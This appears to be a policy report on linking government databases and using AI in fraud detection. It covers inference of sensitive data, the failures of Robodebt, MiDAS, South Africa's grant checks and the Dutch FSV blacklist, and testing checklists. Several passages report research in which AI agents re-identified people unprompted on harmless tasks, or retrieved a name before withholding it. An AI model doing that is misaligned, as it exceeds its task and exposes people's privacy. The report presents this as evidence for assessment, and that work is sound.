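The EU's Court of Justice ruled out that shortcut in case C-184/20, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), which did not involve AI. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that a Lithuanian law required people who receive public funds to declare their interests, including those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and that the authorities published the declarations online. The court held that a partner's name is not in itself special category data, but that readers can deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it. Publishing the name therefore falls under Article 9 of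 the GDPR, according to VBB's *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*. The law firm Wiggin reports that the court reasoned that a narrower reading would treat some types of sensitive data differently from others and would not fit the GDPR as a whole.

Anyone who reviews a combined database therefore has to ask what the fields reveal together. A surname, a choice of school meals and the dates of a few absences may reveal a family's religion, although none of the three would appear on a list of sensitive fields. But a good enough guesser can infer something sensitive from almost any data, and a rule that covers all such data gives officials little guidance. The Lithuanian deduction took one step and would seldom be wrong, while a model that guesses religion from a search history takes many uncertain steps. Measuring how often such guesses are right helps to separate real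 exposure from remote possibility. However, an agency that sets out to infer religion could hardly defend itself by saying that its guesses are poor, because it would still treat them as facts about people.

### Answering questions across everything connected

A reviewer can read through a fixed list of queries, but an AI agent chooses which sources to search. Ten sources can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and nobody will have reviewed them all.

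In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from a few details, typically a name and an employer or university, and compiles a profile from the public web. Each profile took less than ten minutes and cost under $3, and over 90% of the agent's facts were correct. The researchers distinguish between facts the agent finds stated, facts it infers from one source, and facts it can infer only by combining several. In their example of the third kind, a student posts a conference's acceptance email with their name hidden and says it is for their first paper. Another post mentions food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The agent combines these clues with the conference's public list of papers to find the student's name.

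An agent can also identify someone when nobody asked it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of ten-person tables with exactly one person in common. In one scenario, a user asked whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. On harmless requests like this, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of runs, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked for people who appeared in both tables, the rates were 92%, 48% and 85%. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's rate on harmless requests to 7%, with little loss in the quality of its work. The experiment shows that agents do this without being asked, but matching is easy with ten rows, so it doesn't show how often they would do it in a real database.

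The most recent test, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026), used newer models. Wen and Li generated 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, and asked models to name each person. The best five configurations, which included Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, correctly named 47–48% of the people. On a sample of 143 interviews, each of which at least one model had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 named 42% of the people and GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 named 95%. Companies have released stronger models since July, so these figures are more likely to understate than overstate what the best models can do with such interviews.

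Three of the models also named 15–28% of the people without web search, using what they had learned in training. An agent cut off from the internet can therefore still draw on information outside the agency's records, so the assessor should count the model itself as another source.

### Evidence that many inferences are weak, wrong or costly

Most of these experiments used online text, which people fill with clues about themselves. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) ran a contest using official records, described in *Births are difficult to predict*, and the results were much less impressive. Researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. They could train their models on linked registers covering the income, family, housing and social networks of about 4 million people. The best model, a set of decision trees, identified 64% of the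 people who had a child, but 45% of those it predicted would have one did not. A fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on people's life histories did slightly worse, and training on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved performance.

A parallel contest trained models on survey data from fewer than 1,000 people. When Sivak and colleagues compared the best model from each contest on the same people, the survey model predicted better. The survey had asked whether people wanted children, which no register records. An agency that proposes to add a sixth or seventh database should first consider whether any of its databases contains the fact that determines the answer. Births depend partly on luck, but the researchers estimated that chance in conception and pregnancy explains only part of the error. Many of an agency's questions, such as who lives at an address, concern the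 present and may be easier to answer.

Some high accuracy scores are also no better than a simple guess would achieve. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed people's race from their posts with 79% accuracy. But 79% of those people were white, so always answering "white" would have done as well, and Claude did little better than chance at recognising any other group. Accuracy also depends on how strong the cues are. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), open-weight models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 4 always recovered the applicant's demographic group from a de-identified résumé when the cues were obvious. With the faintest cues, success ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

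Errors often follow stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella found that their model correctly identified the gender of only half of the women and the age group of none of the 59 people aged 45 or over, partly because it treated technical questions as evidence that the user was a young man. It wrongly located about half of the Pakistanis in other countries, often the United States or Britain.

Re-identification is also rarer among ordinary people than among those with a public profile. Wen and Li tried it on 1,250 real interviews in which professionals told the AI company Anthropic how they use AI, and verified matches for only 43 (3.4%). In the test with fictional interviews, when the right name appeared in the search results but the model didn't choose it, the model named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

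Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile for an agent that searched the web. At that price, profiling all 78 million people in the American Medicaid databases would cost $78 million to $312 million, but profiling 300 protesters would cost at most $1,200. Cost is therefore a bigger obstacle to profiling whole populations than to profiling people an official has already singled out.

The sceptics are right that AI will often learn little about a randomly chosen person. But an agency still has reason to do the assessment, because a minority may be easy to expose even if the average person isn't, and because wrong inferences also do harm if officials act on them. A separate test is needed to find out how often wrong inferences lead to harm in fraud detection.

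### Testing the combined system on known cases

An agency can measure much of this before it connects anything permanently. The earlier example joined meter readings, a town register and a benefits file by address. The table gives three questions that this combination might answer.

| Question | Sources needed | What an answer could reveal | Known cases for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this claimant live with an undeclared partner? | All three | Fraud, but also a private relationship | Households that agree to say who lives there |
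| Is someone in this home on dialysis, which uses a lot of water? | Meter readings and benefits file | Health, a special category | Volunteer patients, and similar households without one |
| Is someone living here whom the town has not registered? | Meter readings and register | Possibly immigration status | Households that agree to say who lives there |

The assessment could proceed as follows.

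1. List every source the system can reach, including free-text notes, the web and the model's own knowledge.
2. Write down the questions that need at least two of them. Ko and colleagues kept a test scenario only if the task required both tables and neither was enough alone, and the same check works here. Ask caseworkers and investigators what they would type, and consider what a member of staff might ask about a former partner.
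3. Mark the questions whose answers would be sensitive, even if none of the fields is.
4. Collect cases with known answers, from volunteers or invented records. To test linkage, split one volunteer's record in two and see whether the system rejoins it. Include people for whom the right answer is "no match", and enough people from groups that the model may misread, such as older people and those with common surnames.
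5. Put each question to the combined data, to each source alone, and to a rule that always gives the most common answer. Use the strongest model that staff could have, with the same tools.
6. Count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each group. Suppose 20 of 200 volunteer households include an undeclared partner, and the system picks 30 households, 12 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 87%, which is worse than the 90% from always answering "no", yet it has exposed 12 couples and wrongly accused 18 households.
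7. Read the search logs as well as the answers. When Wen and Li told models to protect privacy, 37% of the responses that withheld a name came after a search that had already retrieved it.
8. Where the system answers a question that no approved purpose needs, find the records responsible, remove them or make them less precise, and test again. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, used GPT-4o to trace each guess about a Reddit user's age or sex to the comments behind it, typically about 3% of the user's history. Removing those comments reduced the model's success far more than removing the same number at random.

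A model's failure in a small test is weak evidence of safety. If the model never answers a question correctly in 300 trials, its true success rate could still be about 1%, or 100,000 people in a register of 10 million. The agency should repeat the test whenever it adds a source or changes the model, because changing the model more than doubled the success rate on identical text in the *AgentDoxx* sample.

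## Checking whether combining the data works

Governments lose a great deal of money because the office that makes a payment lacks a fact that another office holds. Auditors measure the loss in the United States in two ways, as improper payments and as fraud. An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount. Federal agencies estimated $186 billion of these for fiscal year 2025, including $153 billion in overpayments, according to *Improper Payments*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Fraud is narrower, because it requires wilful misrepresentation. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimated it at $233 billion to $521 billion a year, based on data from 2018 to 2022, and GAO's *Combating Fraud* equates that to 3–7% of average federal obligations.

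The fraud estimate is larger than the improper payments figure, even though every fraudulent payment is also improper. This is partly because the fraud estimate covers the pandemic years and is meant to include undetected fraud, whereas agencies reported improper payments for only 64 programmes. Neither figure shows how much data sharing could save. The $186 billion in improper payments includes $10 billion in underpayments and $14 billion in payments that may have been correct but lacked the documents to prove it.

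President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* on 20 March 2025 to eliminate "information silos". It tells agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records for finding waste, fraud and abuse, and gave them 30 days to rescind or modify guidance that hindered sharing. It also seeks "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money. These provisions apply only as far as the law allows. The watchdog group POGO objects that the order goes against good data security practice and helps deportations at the expense of privacy. The order sets no test of whether a particular match produces correct answers.

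Sharing can help the people in the records too. American states match the records of families who receive food aid against school enrolment lists, and the children they find get free school meals without filling in a form. Belgium's Crossroads Bank for Social Security, created in 1990, passes data between social security bodies so that people needn't give the same details to each one. Officials also use it to identify households entitled to a reduced energy tariff, which suppliers then apply automatically. These programmes reach people who would never have claimed. Their errors do less harm than errors in fraud detection. In the school meals programme, a wrong match may give a free lunch to a child who doesn't qualify, and a family missed by the matching can still apply on paper.

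### What governments have gained

The best-documented gains come from matching payments against death records. The US Treasury's Do Not Pay service lets agencies check payees against several databases. In December 2023 it gained temporary access to the Social Security Administration's full file of deaths. In the first year, agencies used the file to prevent or recover $113.5 million in improper payments, and the pilot cost the Treasury $4.6 million, according to GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026). The Social Security Administration also paid states $23.8 million that year for death records, which several agencies use. Even if that whole amount were charged to the pilot, the net gain would have been about $85 million. The Treasury's figure of $337 million over three years is a projection. Congress has since made the access permanent.

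A newer check covers payments across the government. According to US Treasury's *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals*, the check had screened 885 million payments and returned about 4,900, worth $99 million, to the agencies for review. Some of the payees may turn out to be alive, so the $99 million may include legitimate payments. But even if every flag were wrong, the check would have delayed only about one payment in 180,000. The UK government reports preventing over £68 million in wrongful pension payments by finding pensions that had continued after a death.

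Other totals combine recoverable money with estimates. In Scotland, public bodies compare payrolls, electoral registers and benefit claims every two years. Audit Scotland's *National fraud exercise saves millions* (2026) values the latest round at £21.7 million, but public bodies can recover or collect only £6 million of that. About £9 million is estimated future savings and income, and Holyrood's *National fraud exercise saves over £20m in two years* (2026) describes the remaining £7 million as an estimate too.

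Estimates of savings from counter-fraud work can change a great deal depending on the definitions used. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) estimates that fraud and error cost British taxpayers £55–81 billion in 2023–24, and calls data analytics a vital tool. UK departments recovered £770 million that year and reported preventing another £413 million, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government report shows quadrupling of detected fraud and error in two years*. A year earlier, the prevention figure had dropped from £334 million to £201 million, mainly because departments had to start submitting their estimates to a panel for checking. The recovery and prevention figures cover all kinds of counter-fraud work. So does the estimate, reported in the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, that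 the benefits department saved £4.5 billion over three years.

Large gains don't always need AI. In *Fraud and Improper Payments*, GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Congress that the Small Business Administration had screened its pandemic loans with a tool that applied fixed rules. The tool identified $4.7 billion in loans that were made to ineligible borrowers or used for unauthorised purposes.

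### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 1% commit fraud. It buys a system that catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The system catches 8,000 of the 10,000 fraudsters, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 honest claimants. Only about 14% of the 57,500 people it flags are guilty. The other 86% are false positives, meaning people flagged by a system who did nothing wrong. In general:

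share of flags that are correct = (fraud rate × catch rate) ÷ (fraud rate × catch rate + honest rate × wrong-flag rate)

With these numbers, the share of flags that are correct is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.0495), or 13.9%. It is low because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 80% of the fraudsters. For the same reason, catching more fraudsters barely improves the result. A system that caught all 10,000 would still be wrong about 83% of the people it flagged. If the agency cut the wrong-flag rate from 5% to 1%, about 45% of the flags would be correct. In a programme where 10% of claimants commit fraud, the original system would be right about 64% of the people it flagged.

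Adding databases can make the flags more or less accurate, depending on how the agency combines them. Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first, its errors are independent, and the agency flags only people who fail both. It would catch 6,400 fraudsters and wrongly flag about 2,500 people, so 72% of its flags would be correct. But if both checks use the same outdated employment record, they will often make the same mistakes, so the second adds little. If the agency runs four independent checks and flags anyone who fails at least one, it will wrongly flag about 184,000 people, nearly a fifth of all honest claimants.

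A system whose flags are right 14% of the time may still be useful, since investigators who picked claimants at random would be right 1% of the time. The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the agency does with it. If an official looks at the file and finds an innocent explanation, the error wastes some staff time. If the system sends a demand for money or stops a payment, the claimant bears the cost. Governments in Australia, the US state of Michigan and South Africa all let automated results count against claimants without adequate checks.

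### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began comparing benefit claims with tax records to look for past overpayments, and it automated the work in 2016. The scheme, which Australians call Robodebt, used record matching and fixed arithmetic, without machine learning.

Many Australian benefits depend on what the claimant earns each fortnight, but the tax office held employers' reports of earnings over a year, or over a period of employment within it. When a tax record showed more income than the claimant had reported, the department wrote to the claimant asking for an explanation. People often had to find payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce evidence, the system spread the income evenly over the period and calculated a debt, often adding a 10% penalty. Before automation, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers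 for records. Robodebt left claimants to disprove the debt, and it sent about 20,000 letters a week in late 2016.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 that she earns that fortnight.

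| | What happened while she was on benefits | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 − A$450 = A$50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Both sets of records are correct, and she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and people who claim benefits for part of a year are among the least likely to have such steady earnings.

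The scheme lasted over four years, partly because the government avoided a court ruling on averaging. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the department didn't appeal. Deanna Amato sued in the Federal Court after the department took her tax refund towards an alleged debt. In November 2019 the government conceded the case, and the court declared the demand invalid because averaged income alone could not show that she owed anything. Days earlier, the government had stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

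Katherine Prygodicz and others brought a class action. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million, and that November it agreed to pay another A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 and called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration". According to his judgment, the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

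A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. Holmes called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before ministers approved the scheme, that averaging did not fit the law. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. Ministers had expected the scheme to save billions of dollars, but it cost the government more than half a billion. The claimants used the commission's evidence to challenge the earlier settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

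These totals show how badly a government can misread its own results. While Robodebt ran, the government counted each false debt that somebody paid as money saved. A programme judged by the money it collects will therefore look more successful as it collects more false debts, until someone challenges them.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It applied fixed rules to compare claimants' reports with employers' reports. One of its methods resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages quarterly, while people claimed benefits weekly, so the system could spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. Someone who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have been earning while on benefits.

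MiDAS then turned the mismatch into a finding of fraud. The system sent the claimant multiple-choice questions, such as whether they had needed the money. It posted many of these to online accounts that people had stopped using, and a claimant who didn't answer in time could automatically receive a fraud finding. The agency demanded repayment, interest, and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. Fraud depends on intent, which wage records don't show, but MiDAS inferred it from a discrepancy and, in many cases, from a failure to respond.

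The agency stopped fully automated findings in 2015 and reviewed its work. It concluded that 93% of a first group of 22,427 automated findings did not involve fraud. A wider review in 2017 reversed 85% of 40,195 automated findings and 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. A reversal meant that the agency could not support the accusation of fraud, so some of these people may still have received too much money through an honest mistake. Findings that involved staff were reversed less often, but the 44% rate suggests that adding an official does not reliably fix a bad match. Officials who start from a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire have little that could show them the system is wrong.

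The agency took Grant Bauserman's tax refunds before it reversed its finding against him. He and others sued, arguing that the state had taken their property without a fair process. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek money from the state for such a violation of the Michigan constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, seven years after the lawsuit began.

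### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's checks can stop a poor person from getting any money, whereas officials in Australia and Michigan demanded back money they had already paid. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays R370 (about US$23) a month to working-age adults who cannot support themselves. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) automatically searches government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, for signs of other income, and asks banks whether more than R624 entered the applicant's account that month. The judgment on the grant describes record matching and a fixed threshold, with no machine learning.

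On 23 January 2025, the High Court of South Africa declared the rules behind both checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. Judge Leonard Twala noted that the parties accepted the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. People remained in them long after they had stopped receiving anything, and SASSA could refuse applicants because of such an entry without asking whether it was still correct. The government argued that applicants should update their own details. Twala called that absurd because the databases belong to the government.

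The bank check used current data but misread it by treating every deposit as income. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit may be a loan or money received for someone else. Some applicants also share an account with relatives. Twala ruled that "income" means money someone receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular payments someone is legally entitled to. He also struck down a rule that barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, which had kept them from showing what a deposit was for.

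Nobody has established how many people the checks wrongly exclude. The applicants in the court case relied on a 2021 research report which suggested that 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million, were refused because employment data was one to two years out of date. That estimate depends on assumptions about how often people change jobs and concerns an earlier version of the rules. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the court appeal they cited a 33% database error rate and said that officials rejected 99% of appeals against refused grants. That rejection rate is little evidence that the first decisions were sound, because people appealing a refusal cannot submit evidence. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the government had also cut the income threshold and required people to apply online, so the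 checks cannot explain the whole drop.

GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026 that the system holds about 15 million people, and that replacing automated checks with human ones would cause "administrative paralysis". They are right about the scale, since spending ten minutes on each person would take 2.5 million staff hours every month. The lawyers conceded that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal. The Treasury also warned that the changes the applicants wanted could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year.

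But staff wouldn't need to examine all 15 million people. SASSA could let the automated check approve people, and ask about any match before refusing anyone. The applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, argued that if the government can afford to help only some of the people in need, it should openly change who qualifies rather than rely on databases that exclude people arbitrarily. Twala found that the government used the checks to reduce the number of recipients. If he is right, the errors served that aim, so the government had little reason to look for them.

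GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* reports that Twala allowed the government to appeal because the case was complex and serious. According to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, the appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant.

### Data that was accurate for something else

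In most of these errors, the records were accurate for their original purpose, but another agency used them to answer a question they weren't suited to.

| Check | What the records showed | What the agency took them to show |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Income over a year or a period of employment | Income in each fortnight on benefits |
| MiDAS | Wages in a quarter | Wages in each week, and an intention to deceive |
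| South African databases | That someone had once registered or received support | That the person has income or support now |
| South African bank check | Money entering an account | Income of the account holder |

The purpose for which an office collects data determines which details it keeps, how often it updates them and which errors it corrects. A tax office that taxes annual income, for example, has no reason to record which fortnight the money arrived in. Purpose limitation is usually treated as a privacy protection, but a change of purpose is also a reason to check whether the data is accurate enough for the new use. Even with a lawful right to the tax data, an agency would have produced the same false debts.

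Death records work better because the paying agency needs almost the same fact that the registrar recorded, though details such as the date of death still matter. GAO's preliminary analysis, which Thomas described to Congress, found that over 58,000 people who had received a health insurance tax credit were dead. About 7,000 had died before they enrolled. The others died later, so at least some of their credits may have been proper.

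Better AI would not necessarily have prevented these failures. A model could estimate fortnightly earnings from annual totals more accurately than simple division, perhaps by learning the usual pattern for each occupation. But its figures for the woman who lost her job in the middle of the year would still be estimates, while her payslips would show what she earned each fortnight. AI could help more by reading those payslips, or by finding cases where the records are not enough to determine fortnightly earnings.

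### Checks before launch and after

An agency could have found most of these faults with a few hundred files and without special software.

1. Write down the exact fact that the decision requires, including the period it covers, and beside it what each source records. "Income in each fortnight" next to "income in the year" would have exposed Robodebt's problem on one sheet of paper.
2. Ask lawyers whether the data could prove that fact in court, and don't launch until somebody has resolved any doubt they raise. Robodebt's lawyers gave their warning before the scheme began.
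3. Extend the earlier test on known cases to closed files in which payslips or interviews have established the truth. Include plenty of seasonal workers, people who changed jobs and people who share bank accounts, and look for discrimination that an average would hide.
4. Measure how old the records are. Take a sample of people whom a database lists as employed or supported, and ask them whether they still are.
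5. Investigate a random sample of all claimants to estimate the real rate of fraud. Then use the formula above to work out how many innocent people the system will flag, and whether there are enough staff to look at each case.
6. Start with a small trial in which a match only prompts an official to investigate. Give some officials the claimant's file without the system's result, and see whether they reach the same conclusion.
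7. Contact people who don't reply, by another route if necessary. In Australia and Michigan, silence counted against claimants, though it often meant that they had moved or had never seen the message.
8. Let people submit new evidence, and record every decision that staff, a tribunal or a court overturns. Set a reversal rate in advance at which the system must stop, and treat a tribunal's finding that the method is unlawful as a reason to stop at once.
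9. Report money recovered, money still owed and estimated future savings separately. Subtract running costs, refunds and compensation, and don't count a disputed debt as a gain until the dispute is over.
10. Look for underpayments with the same data. If a match can find people who received too much but never anyone who received too little, the agency should find out whether the data or its own choice of question is the reason.

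## Following risk labels and checking who is selected

A wrong flag can do harm for years if it stays on file and other offices read it as a finding. Suppose a man tells the tax office that his neighbour drives a suspiciously expensive car, and a clerk enters the tip in a fraud register. A year later, a debt collector finds the neighbour in the register and refuses her a payment plan. An analyst then uses presence in the register as one input to a risk score, a number or label that ranks people by their estimated likelihood of fraud or another outcome. By now the entry no longer shows its source, its date or that nobody checked it, and other offices treat the man's suspicion as fact. Staff at the Dutch tax office did all of these things, though not necessarily to the same person.

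### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households. The benefits office pays first and checks later, which makes fraud easy. From 2011, politicians pressed the office, then a branch of the tax office, to be stricter, and the pressure grew after a criminal group registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. Officials then wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). They often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, and the highest administrative court upheld rulings against the parents. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

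The Dutch data protection regulator found that the benefits office had used nationality unlawfully in three ways (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*). First, the office kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which it did not need. The population register stopped supplying them in 2014, but the tax office still held them for 1.4 million people four years later, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Second, the benefits office used nationality as an input to its risk classification model, a machine learning system that selected applications for staff to check. Third, staff used nationality to search for organised fraud.

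The regulator called the second and third uses discriminatory. The office had a reason to hold some of this data, because foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. But it also used this eligibility data to predict who would cheat, although a less intrusive method would have worked. In July 2017 the tax office wrongly told the regulator that it held no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The benefits office's director corrected this only in April 2019. The regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports.

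### A blacklist that fed other systems

The tax office also kept a register of suspected fraud, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), from November 2013 to February 2020. It was a searchable list and did not use machine learning. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens counted 542,284 entries about at least 244,273 people, some of them children, in *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021). The entries came from anonymous tips, police reports, other public bodies and rules that picked out unusual tax returns. About 1,500 entries concerned victims of fraud. Some parents from the childcare affair were on the list, but the list also covered many other taxes and benefits (DutchNews, 2022).

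The regulator's report shows why an entry did not reliably indicate fraud. Staff had copied about 100,000 entries from older software, and their origin could not be traced. Until early 2018, one directorate uploaded suspicious tax returns in bulk with the "fraud" box already ticked. An employee said that staff corrected about 80% of these returns, usually because people could not prove the costs they had deducted, but conceded that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraud. Two of the three directorates that entered cases did not normally record what an investigation had found, so people stayed on the list as suspects after investigators had cleared them. The software also had no function for permanently erasing an entry.

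Even a request for information could become a risk label. When a town or the police asked the tax office about someone, staff often recorded the request in FSV, reasoning that people whom other agencies ask about often deserve a closer look at their taxes. The register held 45,735 such requests. Whenever staff added an entry, the software showed how many the person already had. According to an internal assessment, one tip meant nothing but two could justify an investigation. A routine request from a town and a tip from a jealous neighbour could therefore together become grounds for suspicion.

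Other systems then used the list. Being listed in FSV raised a person's estimated risk in three models for value-added tax, and the tax office used FSV data in 2013 to set up the risk model for benefits. Debt collectors also consulted FSV. The manual's stated purposes included gathering "possibly other relevant information", which could cover almost anything.

The tax office also sent entries outside the organisation. The consultancy PwC searched about 300,000 emails from 18 shared mailboxes for its report *Onderzoek Gegevensdeling met Derden* (2022) and found 536 disclosures to outsiders, covering more than 12,000 people. About 90% of the disclosures went to public bodies, such as benefit agencies, municipalities and criminal justice organisations. But most of the people appeared in files attached to four emails, three sent to consultancies and one to an employee's private account. PwC identified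 about 125 more mailboxes that were probably relevant and concluded that the true extent of the sharing was much larger.

In a letter to parliament, the junior finance minister described the sharing as relatively limited, with about 300 disclosures concerning 510 people (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2023). The recipients reported that they had found no consequences for anyone and had deleted the data. This is weak reassurance, because each organisation investigated itself and nobody could trace what officials had said by telephone.

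The same letter estimates the harm. It counts 17,337 people whom a listing affected, and some suffered in more than one way:

| Effect of being in FSV | People |
|---|---|
| Intensive supervision for too long | 5,703 |
| The same, with sensitive or criminal data in the entry | 4,870 |
| Wrongly refused a payment plan or debt relief for tax or benefit debts | 3,837 |
| Benefits cut or stopped, with no surviving record of the reason | 3,263 |

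The government offered €375 to people in the first group and €750 to those in the second. It counted another 113,298 people whose tax returns officials had corrected, or whose requests they had refused, for reasons it considered unrelated to FSV. This category is hard to interpret because officials may have been right to correct a return but found the error only because they checked that person more closely than others.

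In April 2022 the regulator fined the tax office €3.7 million for six violations. According to EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), the largest part was €1 million for having no legal basis. Another €750,000 each was for failing to define the purpose in advance and for incorrect and outdated entries. The rest was for poor security, keeping data too long and consulting the internal privacy officer late. The tax office did not appeal. In March 2026 it was still under intensified supervision, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026) shows. Two months later a state commission on discrimination urged the government to suspend data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until it had safeguards, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

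The office that runs such a register can avoid much of this by storing or sharing a label only if it has a source, a date, a status (tip, suspicion or proven fraud) and an expiry date. When an investigation clears someone, the office should delete the label and tell every recipient to do the same. It also has to retrain or correct any model trained on the label.

### How checks produce their own evidence

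Risk labels can appear to confirm themselves. For example, two districts might each have 10,000 claimants, with errors in 5% of claims. Officials might check twice as many people in the northern district because of old tips.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 500 | 500 |
| People checked | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 100 | 50 |
| Errors found per 1,000 claimants | 10 | 5 |
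| Errors found per 100 checks | 5 | 5 |

An analyst who divides the errors by the number of claimants will conclude that the north is twice as risky. If the agency then distributes its checks in proportion to the errors found, the north will get two-thirds of them every year, although its claimants are no more likely to make errors. If it instead sends all 3,000 checks to the district with the higher score, it will find about 150 errors in the north and none in the south, and the gap will look even larger. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions create the data that seems to justify them.

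Dividing the cases found by the number of checks corrects for some districts being checked more than others, but only if officials choose people within each district at random and examine them equally thoroughly. An official who has seen a fraud label may ask for more receipts and so find more mistakes. The random sample of claimants that an agency needs to estimate its fraud rate also helps avoid these biases, provided that the investigators don't know who has a high score.

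### Audits of five welfare systems

Outsiders have examined several systems that choose benefit claimants for investigation. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports studied those used in Rotterdam with Wired (2023), France with Le Monde (2023), Sweden with Svenska Dagbladet (2024), and Amsterdam with MIT Technology Review and Trouw (2025). Amnesty International studied Denmark's in *Coded Injustice* (2024).

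| System | Design | Main evidence | Who was more exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, 2017–2021 | Machine learning with 315 inputs, trained on 12,707 past investigations | The model and its training data | Women, parents, young people and people with poor Dutch |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check, piloted in 2023 | Machine learning with 15 inputs, trained on about 3,400 past investigations | The city's tests and a pilot on about 1,600 applications | First foreigners and men, then Dutch citizens and women |
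| France's family benefits fund | A statistical score from about 40 inputs | Source code of earlier versions | People with low incomes, the unemployed and disabled people in work |
| Denmark's benefits agency | Up to 60 models, drawing on linked registers | Documents and interviews | People with unusual households or ties abroad |
| Sweden's social insurance agency | Machine learning, with a secret design | Results for about 6,000 people selected in 2017 | Women, people of foreign background, and people with low incomes or no degree |

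The evidence varies in strength. Auditors of Rotterdam's model could change one characteristic at a time and see how the score changed, but a higher score does not by itself show that the model is wrong about a group. The Swedish data is better for this purpose because it includes the outcomes of investigations, so the reporters could count the people the system had selected who had done nothing wrong. The Danish study shows which facts the models use, but not how often they are wrong about different groups.

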